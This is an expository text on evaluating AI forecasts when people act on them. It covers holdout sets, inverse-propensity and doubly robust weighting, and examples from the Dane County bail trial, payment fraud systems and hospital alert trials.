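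In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. They compared the judge (their term for the commissioner) alone, the judge with the tool, and the tool alone. They counted a decision as wrong if the judge released someone who went on to commit a new crime, or set bail for someone who wouldn't have committed one if released.

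Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it more often, in about 76% of cases instead of 70%, but did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions.

The random draw makes it possible to compare how often judges set needless bail in the two groups, even though nobody can observe what a person given bail would have done if released. The draw makes the groups alike, so the share of people who would have stayed out of trouble if released should be the same in both. The judge either correctly releases such a person or sets needless bail. If correct releases are more common in one group, needless bail must therefore be rarer there by the same amount.

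In Imai and colleagues' slightly earlier version of the data, for example, 494 of 943 people (52.4%) got a signature bond and committed no new crime when the judge had no printout, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) when the judge had one. Needless bail was therefore about 0.7 points less common with the printout. The share of people who got a signature bond and did commit a new crime was 22.4% without the printout and 21.3% with it. The judge's overall rate of wrong decisions was about 1.7 points lower with the printout, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

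The evaluators knew what the tool would have recommended, although nobody let it decide a case by itself. The 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the counts for the 943 cases in which the judge had no printout.

| | Tool advised release | Tool advised cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chose a signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge set cash bail | 89 | 149 |

When the judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation, both were right or both were wrong, so those cases cancel out of the comparison. In the 195 cases where only the tool recommended bail, the judge released the person and the outcome is on record. In the 89 cases where only the judge chose bail, nobody knows what would have happened if the person had been released, so the comparison gives only a range of possible results.

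Even so, Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that the tool alone would have set needless bail more often than the judge. For new crimes, the judge alone was clearly better if a needless bail order is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which was better. The researchers also had Llama 3, an open-weight language model, make the same decisions, and it too would have set needless bail more often than the judge. Llama 3 is far weaker than today's models, so this result is little evidence of how they would do.

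*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of the full trial. The tool changed some decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58% when he did not. But 28% of people in the printout group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

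The researchers' best guess is that the scores were poor at separating high-risk people from low-risk ones, and that bail deterred hardly anyone. They infer the first from the small difference in how often people with high and low scores missed court. This would normally be weak evidence, since successful action can make a good forecast look bad. But they also estimate that the bail decision affected the behaviour of only about 5% of people. If so, acting on the scores can't have prevented enough missed court dates to have that effect.

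### Outcomes that stay hidden

The Dane County trial withheld the score in 943 cases, but a judge still had to decide them, and set cash bail in 238. The judge set bail more often for people the tool rated as risky, in 149 of the 344 cases where it recommended bail. An evaluator who wanted to know what share of those 344 people would have committed a crime if released would be missing 43% of the outcomes, probably those of the people who worried the judge most. Without further assumptions, the share could lie anywhere in a range 43 percentage points wide.

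Withholding a forecast therefore shows the baseline outcome but not the no-action outcome. If managers in the worked example act on 20 of the 100 withheld cases anyway and 32 of the other 80 end in harm, the no-action rate could be anywhere from 32% to 52%, depending on how many of the 20 would have ended in harm without action. The rate is 40% if the managers chose the 20 at random, but the evaluator usually can't assume that. To measure it directly, the evaluator would have to pick cases at random and have managers take no action on them, which is much harder to justify than withholding a score.

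By contrast, a forecast about the effect of an action can't be checked unless someone takes the action. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking an oracle whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone gives the treatment even when the answer is hidden.

### How a holdout set can fail

Staff who see most of the scores may learn to guess the rest. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, interviewed Jason Hanson, the commissioner who held the great majority of the hearings. He said he had become better at guessing the tool's output when he had no printout, though he usually couldn't be sure.

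If managers in the worked example guessed correctly in half of the withheld high-risk cases and acted on those, the harm rate in the holdout set would fall from 40% to 25%. That is halfway between the two forecasters' figures, so the forecasters would tie. A sign of such guessing is that staff act more and more often on withheld cases with high sealed scores. Their rate of action can be compared with the rate on such cases in a silent trial, before staff had seen any scores.

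What staff have learned from earlier forecasts is arguably part of the tool's benefit. If so, the holdout set measures what one more forecast adds for people who have already read thousands, but it understates what the organisation gained by buying the AI.

Action on the other cases can also affect the withheld ones. For example, if a forecast about some machines leads managers to replace a faulty batch of parts, the withheld machines may get new parts too. Fewer of them will then fail, and a correct forecast will look too high. Managers may also neglect the withheld cases. Suppose they would have acted on 20% of high-risk cases without an AI, but now spend all their time on the cases it flags. The harm rate in the holdout set will be 40% instead of 34%, and the forecasts will appear to prevent 30 harms per 100 cases when they prevent 24. An organisation can look for such spillover by withholding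 a larger share of answers in some places than in others. If the harm rate in the holdout set changes with the share, the other cases are affecting the withheld ones.

Ben-Michael and colleagues had to assume that what happened in one hearing did not affect the others. They also assumed that the printout affected people's behaviour only through the judge's decision, which requires that the people arrested did not know about it. But Greiner and colleagues report that the commissioner ordinarily mentioned the tool when announcing a decision, and that a member of staff often reminded him if he forgot. Someone who hears in court that they are considered likely to commit a crime might behave differently. This could distort the comparison between the two groups, although their similar outcomes suggest that any overall effect was small. It would not distort a check of the withheld scores, because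 nobody read those out.

Staff may also override the random draw. A doctor who is worried about a patient might open a sealed forecast, which would leave the holdout set with patients at lower risk than average. Suppose managers unseal 20 of the 100 withheld forecasts, all from the half with a 60% risk. Of the remaining 80 cases, about 28 (35%) will end in harm. Adding the 20 cases back doesn't help, because managers have now acted on them. If that cuts their risk by three quarters, the rate for all 100 will be 31%, which is further from the 40% expected if nobody had acted. The evaluator can say only that between 28 and 48 of the 100 would have ended in harm without any action.

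The best protection is to make overrides rare and log them. In Dane County, the software would not print the scores in odd-numbered cases, and everyone in the courtroom could see the case number and notice a mistake. Greiner and colleagues are confident that all but a few cases were handled as the draw required. A hospital may have to allow overrides in emergencies, but it can still count them. It can also compare the cases where the forecast was withheld with those where it was shown, using facts recorded before the draw, such as age and the forecast. A difference too large to be due to chance suggests that someone has interfered.

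Finally, staff may get the same answer from somewhere else. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that people must not put a question to a second oracle after erasing the first one's answer, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second's answer. A comment on Dai's post extends this to organisations that each run their own oracle and make their own random draws. If two AIs make similar forecasts for the 1,000 high-risk cases and each withholds 10% of them independently, only about 10 cases will have no forecast, compared with 100 if they share a draw. The evaluator can't arrange a shared draw with a general-purpose chatbot that a nurse consults privately, and so should ask staff what else they used.

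### Choosing what to randomise

An organisation can prevent some of these failures by randomly selecting people, members of staff, sites or periods and withholding all the forecasts for each one selected, instead of selecting case by case.

| Unit | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Gives the most precise result for a given number of withheld answers | The same staff handle both kinds of case and can learn to guess |
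| Person the forecast is about | Staff can't remember a score from an earlier visit | Staff can still learn from other people's scores |
| Clinician or manager | Those who never see scores can't learn from them | Clinicians differ in skill and in the cases they get |
| Site | Colleagues at a site can't pass scores on to each other | There are few sites, and they may differ in many ways |
| Period, such as alternate weeks | A whole site follows one rule at a time | Staff remember what they learned, and some cases run from one period into the next |

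Larger units make the estimate less precise, because cases handled by the same person or site tend to resemble each other. If each unit contains *m* cases and the correlation between outcomes in the same unit is *ρ*, the holdout set is only as precise as a set of independent cases smaller by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Suppose the 100 withheld cases come from five managers with 20 cases each, and the correlation is 0.05. The factor is 1.95, so the 100 cases are equivalent to about 51 independent ones, and the interval widens from 30–50% to about 27–53%. That still rules out 10%, but five managers may not be typical of the rest. If the cases come from two sites with 50 each, with the same correlation, they are equivalent to only about 29 independent ones.

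In Dane County, Greiner and colleagues randomised by hearing instead of by person. The tool's developers had also treated each hearing separately, and a draw based on the case number was easy for everyone in court to follow. But someone arrested again could have a printout at one hearing and not at the next, and the commissioner might remember the earlier printout. Ben-Michael and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing only first arrests. The same research group randomised by person in three trials in another state.

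## Estimating accuracy from the cases left alone

A holdout set shows how good an AI's forecasts are for the kind of case it contains. An organisation may also want one score for all its forecasts, so that it can compare forecasters or track one over several years. In the original version of the worked example, managers leave 9,100 cases alone: the 9,000 low-risk cases, which gave them no reason to act, and the 100 high-risk cases whose forecasts the organisation withheld. High-risk cases are 10% of all cases but only about 1% of those left alone, so a plain average over these 9,100 cases would mostly measure how well the AI forecasts the easy, low-risk ones.

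Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for the underrepresentation of high-risk cases among the cases left alone. A case's propensity, in this example, is the probability that managers leave it alone, given what the organisation knew beforehand. It is 10% for a high-risk case, because the organisation chose that rate, and 100% for a low-risk case. The evaluator weights each case left alone by one divided by its propensity. A high-risk case whose forecast was withheld therefore counts ten times, once for itself and nine times for similar cases in which managers saw the forecast and acted.

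### The formula and why it works

Suppose there are *N* cases. For case *i*, let *L*ᵢ be the squared gap between the forecast and the baseline outcome, let *e*ᵢ be the propensity, and let *A*ᵢ be 1 if managers left the case alone and 0 if they didn't. The estimated Brier score is

(1/*N*) × Σ *A*ᵢ*L*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ.

The evaluator divides by the total number of cases, including those that managers acted on. The cases they acted on add nothing to the sum, because *A*ᵢ is 0 for them, so the evaluator never needs their missing baseline outcomes.

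The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the random draw equals the score the evaluator would get from seeing every baseline outcome. The draw takes no account of how a case will turn out, so *A*ᵢ averages *e*ᵢ whatever the value of *L*ᵢ. The average contribution of case *i* is therefore

*e*ᵢ × *L*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ = *L*ᵢ,

and adding these up and dividing by *N* gives the true score.

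*Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2025) proves this result for squared error, even if the forecasting model is wrong, under three conditions. First, every kind of case must have some chance of being left alone. Second, among cases with the same recorded facts, the chance of being left alone must be unrelated to how a case would turn out. Third, the recorded outcome of a case left alone must be the outcome that leaving it alone would produce, which can fail if, for example, action on other cases affects it. Choosing cases at random, at known rates, meets the first two conditions but doesn't guarantee the third. An evaluator who has to estimate each case's chance of being left alone from ordinary records can't assume the second condition holds either.

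For the worked example, the calculation is as follows.

| Group | Cases left alone | Sum of squared errors | Weight | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 9,000 | 427.5 | 1 | 427.5 |
| High-risk | 100 | 24 | 10 | 240 |
| Total | 9,100 | 451.5 | | 667.5 |

The plain average is 451.5 / 9,100 = 0.0496, which makes the AI look about a quarter better than it is. The weighted estimate is 667.5 / 10,000 = 0.0668, which equals the true score on baseline outcomes.

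*Prediction under interventions* (2023) adapts the Brier score to treatment drop-in, when patients start treatment before the outcome is observed. The evaluator stops following a patient who leaves the treatment plan being tested, and weights each remaining patient by the inverse of the probability of staying on the plan that long.

### When a propensity is zero

Positivity means that every kind of case has some chance of being observed under the condition being tested. If that chance, the propensity, is zero for some kind of case, weighting can't correct for it, because there are no observed cases of that kind to weight.

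Suppose again that half of the 1,000 high-risk cases have a 60% risk and half a 20% risk, and that only the managers can tell which are which. The managers refuse to do without forecasts for the riskier half, so the organisation withholds 100 forecasts from the safer half instead. The propensity is now 20% in the safer half, where each withheld case gets a weight of 5, and zero in the riskier half. About 20 of the 100 withheld cases will end in harm. The weighted estimate will be 0.0528 for the AI and 0.0513 for the rival that gave every high-risk case a 10% risk, so the less accurate forecaster will get the better (lower) score.

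Which forecaster is better depends on whether more than 30% of the riskier 500 cases would have ended in harm if managers had left them alone. Nobody observed that, and withholding more answers from the safer half would not reveal it. The evaluator can make an assumption about those cases or limit the claim to the other 9,500.

Zero propensities are common when a computer applies a fixed cutoff. In *Virtual Control Group*, a paper from Meta, Moshe Tocker (2022) simulated a fraud system that blocked every payment above a risk threshold, and tried several ways of estimating the share of blocked payments that were fraudulent. Inverse-propensity weighting, with propensities estimated from the data, was typically off by 13.5 percentage points, and its 95% intervals contained the true figure only 24% of the time. A regression that predicted fraud from the features of each payment was typically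 off by 3 points. But in the simulation, fraud followed the same simple pattern on both sides of the threshold, and an evaluator of a real system wouldn't know whether that was true.

### The price of small propensities

A small propensity is enough to keep the estimate unbiased, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on a few cases. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) gives the usual formula, due to the statistician Leslie Kish:

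(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If the organisation withholds 10% of high-risk forecasts, the effective sample size is 10,000² / (9,000 × 1² + 100 × 10²), or about 5,260. If it withholds 1%, the 10 withheld cases have a weight of 100 each, and the effective sample size falls to about 920, even though the number of cases left alone falls only from 9,100 to 9,010.

Even the figure of 920 may be misleadingly reassuring, because most of it comes from low-risk cases, which can't be used to check the high-risk forecasts. Only 10 cases are now available for that. The rival will beat the correct forecaster if two or fewer of the 10 end in harm, which has about a 17% chance of happening. With 100 withheld cases, the rival's chance of winning was less than one in 1,000.

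The loss can be far larger in real data. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* used stroke patients' records to estimate how well an AI's treatment recommendations would have worked. The weights multiplied over successive decisions, and the largest was almost a million billion. Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of about 94 for the 44,894 patients. *Clipped or Unclipped?* (2026) used a log of 12.4 million recommendations from a system that favoured some of its 80 items, to estimate what would happen if the system showed them all equally often. The largest weight was 12,500, and the effective sample size was about 20,000, or 0.16% of the total.

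### Getting more from the same cases

The table uses the worked example to compare three common ways to reduce the random error in a weighted estimate. It gives the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the estimate and the true score, 0.0668, when the software makes a separate random draw for each high-risk case. Even an evaluator who could see all 10,000 baseline outcomes would have an error of about 0.0019, because chance affects the outcomes themselves.

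| Estimator | Error when withholding 10% | Error when withholding 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 0.0031 | 0.0084 |
| Weights clipped at 20 | 0.0031 | 0.0194 |
| Self-normalised weights | 0.0027 | 0.0065 |
| Doubly robust, with good predictions | 0.0021 | 0.0036 |

Clipping lowers every weight above a chosen limit to that limit. This prevents a single case from dominating the result, but the clipped cases are then counted as fewer cases than they represent. A limit of 1 would remove the correction entirely. With 1% withholding, a limit of 20 cuts the weight of each withheld case from 100 to 20. The random part of the error falls from 0.0084 to 0.0025, but the estimate becomes too low by 0.0192 on average.

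Clipping is most useful when a few weights are much larger than the rest. In a simulation of an advertising system, *Beyond IPS* (2026) found that limits of 10, 20 and 100 gave almost the same accuracy. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested clipping on records in which no propensity was below 2%, so no weight could exceed 50, and found that it did not typically improve the estimates at any limit. An organisation that sets its own propensities can avoid extreme weights by setting a similar minimum.

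Self-normalising means dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of cases. The two differ when the draw picks more or fewer cases than expected. Suppose the software withholds 120 high-risk forecasts instead of 100. The weights then sum to 10,200, and plain weighting gives 0.0716, because it counts the high-risk group as 1,200 cases. Dividing by 10,200 lowers the estimate to 0.0701. This introduces some bias, because the divisor depends on the draw, but in this example the bias is below 0.0002.

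The gain can be much larger when the weights are extreme. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) tested self-normalising on rankings of 14 items. For one estimator, the squared bias rose from 1.0 to 4.0, but the variance fell from 314 to 6.5.

The doubly robust estimator adds a prediction of each case's squared error, *h*ᵢ. This can come from a separate model or from earlier data. The formula is

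(1/*N*) × Σ [*h*ᵢ + (*A*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ) × (*L*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ)].

The evaluator starts with the predicted error for every case, including those that managers acted on. For each case left alone, the evaluator then adds the actual error minus the predicted error, multiplied by the usual weight. If the propensities are right, these corrections average *L*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ, so the predicted errors cancel out and the estimate is unbiased however bad they were. If the propensities are wrong but the predicted errors are right on average, the corrections average zero and the estimate is still unbiased. The estimator is called doubly robust because either condition is enough.

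In the worked example, a good prediction of the squared error is 0.24 for each high-risk case and 0.0475 for each low-risk one. The weights then multiply only the differences between the actual and predicted squared errors. These differences are smaller than the squared errors themselves. Even a poor prediction helps. If the evaluator based the high-risk prediction on cases that managers had acted on, it would be 0.18 instead of 0.24, but the estimate's error with 10% withholding would rise only from 0.0021 to 0.0022.

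The method requires an extra model, which the evaluator has to build without using the outcomes that the model will help to score. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, suggest splitting the data and using one part to build the model and the other for scoring. Small propensities are still a problem with this method. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) proves that the variance still grows roughly in proportion to one divided by the propensity.

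In a case like this one, an organisation can get the same benefit more simply by drawing exactly 100 of the 1,000 high-risk forecasts instead of making a separate 10% draw for each. The number withheld then can't vary, and plain weighting also has an error of 0.0021. This requires knowing all 1,000 cases before the draw, or drawing in batches, such as one from every ten.

### Scoring a forecaster that nobody has used

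Off-policy evaluation means using records made under one forecaster or decision rule to estimate how another would have performed. The withheld cases make it easy to evaluate forecasters this way. Nobody saw a forecast for them, so their outcomes would have been the same whichever forecaster the organisation was using. The evaluator gives a second forecaster the information that was available at the time and scores its forecasts with the same weights.

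The rival that gave the high-risk group a 10% risk has squared errors totalling 33 on the 100 withheld cases. Multiplying that total by the weight of 10 and adding the same 427.5 for the low-risk cases gives a score of 757.5 / 10,000 = 0.0758, against 0.0668 for the AI. The AI would also have ranked first under a plain average, but by 0.001 instead of 0.009.

A plain average can rank the wrong forecaster first. Suppose a third forecaster is better at telling low-risk cases apart. It correctly gives 900 of them a 14% risk and the other 8,100 a 4% risk, but it gives the high-risk group a 15% risk. Its plain average is 0.0494, slightly better than the AI's 0.0496, because the gain on 9,000 low-risk cases outweighs the loss on 100 high-risk ones. Its weighted score is 0.0722, much worse than the AI's.

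The evaluator can also estimate how many harms a different decision rule would lead to. To do this, the evaluator counts harms only in cases where managers happened to do what the new rule would require, and divides each by the probability that they would do so. In the example year, managers left 100 high-risk cases alone, of which 40 ended in harm, and acted on 900, of which 90 ended in harm. Leaving all the high-risk cases alone would therefore have led to about 40 / 0.1 = 400 harms, and acting on all of them to about 90 / 0.9 = 100. If the rival's forecast of 10% would not have prompted anyone to act, switching to the rival would lead to about 300 more harms a year. The organisation can estimate this without making the switch, but the estimate depends on a guess about how managers would respond to the rival, which the rival's Brier score does not.

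The training data of any forecaster tested this way must not include the outcomes of the test cases. There is a real risk that it will when the organisation tests a new model on last year's records. If the evaluator tries dozens of forecasters on the same 100 withheld cases, the best score will probably be due partly to luck. Testing the winner on a fresh set of withheld cases gives a fairer estimate of its accuracy.

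### How payment firms and lenders use random exceptions

The payments company Stripe used this approach to check its fraud model in the 2010s. When the model blocked a payment, Stripe couldn't see whether that payment would have turned out to be fraudulent, and so couldn't tell whether the model was right. Michael Manapat, then a manager at Stripe, explained the approach in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk recorded in May 2018.

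In the simplest version, Stripe let through a random 5% of the payments that the model would have blocked and gave each a weight of 20. Manapat illustrated this with made-up figures for a million payments. The model scores 100,000 of them above 50, the threshold for blocking. Stripe lets 5,000 of these through, and 4,000 prove fraudulent. That implies 80,000 fraudulent payments among the 100,000, so 80% of the payments the model would block are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below the threshold, so the model catches 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. Without the weights, it would seem to catch only 4,000 of 14,000, or 29%.

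Stripe later varied the propensity with the score. It let through more of the payments just above the threshold, where the model was least certain, and very few of those the model scored as almost certainly fraudulent, which made the check less costly. The software recorded each payment's score, its propensity, what the model would have done and what Stripe actually did, so Stripe could test any number of new models or thresholds on the same payments. Dudík and colleagues call such a record of the probabilities "perfect logging", and say that engineering constraints often make the exact propensities hard to obtain in large systems.

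Manapat also described two problems. The first was that the model's accuracy fluctuated when Stripe initially plotted it over a rolling 90-day window. Payments with the highest scores might have a propensity of one in 10,000, so one of them entering or leaving the window could move the whole estimate. The second was that payments are not independent, since a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat's solution was to make one random decision for the whole checkout session. To measure the uncertainty, he recommended bootstrapping, which means drawing a new sample of the same size from the records, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result, perhaps 1,000 times, to see how much it varies. If the organisation randomises by session, it should also resample whole sessions.

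Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale*, a more recent guide, describes a system that can do more than block or allow a payment. For instance, it can ask the customer to pass an extra identity check. The system picks the option with the highest expected profit. The guide says that Stripe runs experiments continuously, but not whether it still randomly lets through some payments it would otherwise block.

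The Dutch payments company Adyen randomly selects a very small percentage of all payments and completes them whatever their risk score, according to its document *Control traffic*. Adyen's *Why was a payment allowed by Control Traffic?* calls this "an industry-standard practice" and tells merchants that some fraud will get through as a result. Adyen also keeps these payments out of manual review, so that a human reviewer can't undo the random choice.

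Some payments are never eligible, including those of €2,000 or more, those that Adyen has refused several times in a row, and those that match a merchant's block list, so their propensity is zero. A merchant can therefore use the data to estimate how often Adyen's system wrongly blocks a €50 payment, but not a €5,000 one. The exclusions are sensible because letting through a fraudulent €5,000 payment is expensive, but they remove the cases where a mistake costs most.

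Some firms can't make such exceptions. Tocker notes that rules or a product's design may prevent them, and that letting fraud through is expensive. Checking payments by hand isn't an easy substitute, because reviewers are costly and often wrong.

Lenders have the same problem, because they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used unusual data from the online lender Monedo, which had approved some loans at random. Every applicant in that sample had the same chance of approval, so a plain average over it was an unbiased test. They used this test to see how well other methods would have done without the random approvals.

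Reweighting the ordinary approved loans did not help. Estimates of the Brier score from approved loans alone were typically off by 0.031. Reweighting them by estimated propensities raised the error to 0.035, and a doubly robust method raised it to 0.051. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that reweighted data still lack the kinds of people whom the lender always rejected. They also blame the difficulty of predicting errors from so many features. A method that used existing risk scores to guess the missing outcomes was off by only 0.007. The formulas for weighting and doubly robust estimation are the same with or without randomisation, but at Monedo neither method was an adequate substitute for randomising.

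### Checking the calculation

A mistake in the propensities can produce a plausible but wrong score, so an evaluator should check that the weights sum to about the number of cases. In the worked example, they sum to 9,000 × 1 + 100 × 10 = 10,000. If the software makes a separate draw for each high-risk case, the sum should be between about 9,810 and 10,190 in 95% of years. When managers refused to do without forecasts for the riskier half of the group, the weights summed to 9,500, which would have revealed the problem. The evaluator should make this check before self-normalising, which forces the weights to the right total and hides any shortfall.

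The total can be correct even if one group has too much weight and another too little, because the errors can cancel out. The check is therefore worth repeating for each range of forecasts and each site. Comparisons of facts recorded before the draw, such as age, should also use the weights.

The largest weight shows how much the result depends on one case. At 10% withholding, each high-risk case has 0.1% of the total weight, and at 1% withholding, each has 1%. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* found that estimates with a larger maximum weight tended to have larger errors, although clipping that weight didn't reduce the errors. A large maximum weight is a reason to distrust an estimate and to recalculate it without that case to see how much it changes.

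The evaluator should compare the logged propensities with how often the software withheld a forecast. At a logged rate of 10%, it should withhold between about 81 and 119 of 1,000 forecasts in 95% of years. If it withheld only 50, a weight of 10 would count them as 500 cases, and the AI's score would be 0.0548 instead of 0.0668. If a software fault skipped the draw for a random half of the cases, the true propensity was 5%, and a weight of 20 corrects the estimate. But reweighting won't correct it if staff unsealed the forecasts for the cases that worried them most, because the cases that remain are safer.

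## How many cases to leave alone, and at what cost

Withholding a forecast lets evaluators observe one more baseline outcome, but someone the forecast would have protected may come to harm. In the original version of the worked example, withholding 100 high-risk forecasts leads to about 30 extra harms, while withholding low-risk ones causes none, because managers leave those cases alone anyway.

How many cases the evaluator needs depends on the question. To estimate a harm rate *q* to within *d* either way, with 95% confidence, the number is about

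*n* = 1.96² × *q*(1 − *q*) / *d*².

| What the evaluator wants to know about the high-risk group | Withheld cases | Extra harms |
|---|---|---|
| Whether 40% or 10% is closer to the truth, with a 4% chance of error | 30 | 9 |
| The harm rate to within 10 points | 92 | 28 |
| The harm rate to within 5 points | 369 | 111 |
| The harm rate to within 2 points | 2,305 | 691 |

Halving the margin of error quadruples the harm, and a margin of 2 points would take more than two years' worth of high-risk cases. Choosing between two forecasters who disagree widely takes far fewer cases than measuring the harm rate precisely.

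The evaluator can leave even fewer cases alone if outcomes arrive quickly, because the test can stop as soon as the answer is clear. A harm is four times as likely if the true rate is 40% as if it is 10%, and a case without harm is two-thirds as likely. The evaluator can multiply these factors together as outcomes come in, and stop when the product reaches 20, which supports the 40% rate, or falls to 1/20, which supports the 10% rate. That takes about 11 cases on average, or about 3 extra harms, and the chance of choosing the wrong rate is below 5%. If outcomes take a year to arrive, however, the evaluator will have withheld all the forecasts before seeing any outcomes.

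A check is worthwhile if, on average, it prevents more harm than it causes, which it can do only by changing someone's decision. Switching to the rival forecaster would lead to 300 more harms a year. A check that results in 30 extra harms is therefore worthwhile if it has more than a 10% chance of preventing a year of that mistake, while for a check that results in 9, the chance need only be above 3%.

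### What withholding cost in randomised trials

The figure of 30 extra harms per 100 withheld forecasts applies only if the managers' actions work. An organisation often doesn't know whether acting on its own tool's forecasts works, and trials that withheld alerts at random have had very different results.

One of the kidney-alert trials described earlier found no overall harm from silencing alerts. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), software at six American hospitals randomly showed or silenced alerts for 6,030 patients. The alerts reported existing injuries, so they were not forecasts, but silencing them raises the same question of whether patients are harmed. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had died, started dialysis or developed a more severe injury. At the two non-teaching hospitals,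 death was more common with alerts, so silencing them may have saved lives. But the researchers noticed this difference between teaching and non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the results, and a review of every death at those two hospitals did not find a way the alerts could have caused the extra deaths. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a meta-analysis, concludes that such alerts are unlikely to cut deaths by as much as 10%.

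Withholding warnings did much more harm in a Taiwanese trial of an AI that uses electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate patients' risk of death. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, randomised 15,965 hospital patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients whose doctors could receive the AI's warnings died, compared with 4.3% of the others. That is about 7 extra deaths per 1,000 patients without the warnings, although the confidence interval only just excludes no effect.

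The AI flagged only about 10% of patients as high-risk, and they received most of the benefit. If they received all of it, withholding a warning raised their risk of death by about 7 percentage points, so a holdout set of 100 such patients would lead to about 7 extra deaths.

This result is unusual. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* found no other randomised trial that reported a mortality benefit as its primary outcome. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a trial of a similar AI that looks for weak pumping of the heart. In that trial, 4.3% of patients died with the tool and 4.5% without it, a difference well within chance. Doctors ordered heart scans equally often in both groups, so the tool probably changed little. *Strategies for Embedding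 Prediction Models in Clinical Decision-Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) lists two more hospital trials. One found 35.6% lower mortality when staff had the warnings, and the other found no difference.

Outside medicine, Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied an algorithm that scores children's risk of being taken into foster care. Teams of American social workers use the score when deciding which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Grimon and Mills made it available for a random share of 4,681 cases. Children whose cases had the score available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, so the other children had about 27% more than they would have had with it.

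The teams with the tool did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills think that the score let them focus instead on other information, such as recent changes in a family. An organisation that judged the harm of withholding scores by counting how often staff act on high ones would have concluded that withholding them did no harm.

An organisation that hasn't tested its tool in a trial should start by leaving a small number of cases alone. After the first few dozen, it can compare them with the rest to estimate roughly how much is lost by leaving a case alone, and then decide how many more it can justify.

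### Retraining an AI on altered outcomes

An organisation may also want withheld cases to retrain its AI as conditions change. Retraining on ordinary records can be dangerous. Suppose the organisation in the worked example retrains its AI every year on the previous year's outcomes. In the first year the AI forecasts 40% for the high-risk group, managers act, and 10% of the cases end in harm. The retrained AI forecasts 10%, managers do nothing, and 40% end in harm. The next version forecasts 40% again, so the group alternates between 100 and 400 harms a year, an average of 250, even though the underlying risk never changes.

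*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) compares four ways of dealing with this when the underlying risk changes. *N* is the number of cases per unit of time.

| Strategy | What the new model learns from | How the total cost grows with *N* |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout | Randomly chosen cases in which nobody saw a score | As *N*^(2/3), at best |
| No update | Nothing, because the old model stays in use | At least in proportion to *N* |
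| Naïve update | Recorded outcomes of cases in which people saw a score | At least in proportion to *N* |
| Any alternative that leaves a lasting average error | Any other data | At least in proportion to *N* |

They also use an imaginary "oracle" as a benchmark. It can observe baseline outcomes without withholding any scores.

The cost of a case is the harm beyond what would occur with a perfect score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume that this cost is proportional to the model's mean squared error, and that the error from limited training data is inversely proportional to the number of training cases. They also assume that the underlying risk changes gradually but enough to matter, that the mix of cases changes gradually too, and that cases are independent and arrive at a steady average rate.

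The *N*^(2/3) result comes from balancing three costs. Withheld cases go without a score, a model trained on few cases makes errors, and any model becomes outdated between updates. The total cost is lowest when the size of each holdout set and the frequency of updates both grow in proportion to *N*^(1/3). An organisation with 1,000 times as many cases would update 10 times as often and withhold 10 times as many cases each time. Its total cost would be 100 times as high, so its cost per case would be one-tenth as high. The other strategies leave an error that doesn't shrink as *N* grows, so their cost per case doesn't fall to zero.

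If the organisation can't update the model more often, part of the cost will grow in proportion to *N* even with a holdout set, because the model becomes outdated between updates. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that in this case the holdout strategy costs almost the same as the oracle when *N* is large and updates are frequent enough, while the other strategies still cost more.

These results are about large populations and don't show that a clinic with 500 patients should withhold anything. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that no other method can avoid a lasting error. Their argument depends on not knowing how people responded to the scores, and they accept that other methods may be more efficient when records are better or the risk is stable. They do rule out learning from people who received a score but no treatment, because staff may have left those people untreated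 when they looked safer than their scores suggested.

### The best size for a retraining set

An audit of a single harm rate needs about the same number of withheld cases in a small organisation as in a large one. For retraining, a larger organisation has more to gain from each withheld case, because a better model helps in every later case and larger organisations have more cases.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

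*k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*) × (*N* − *n*),

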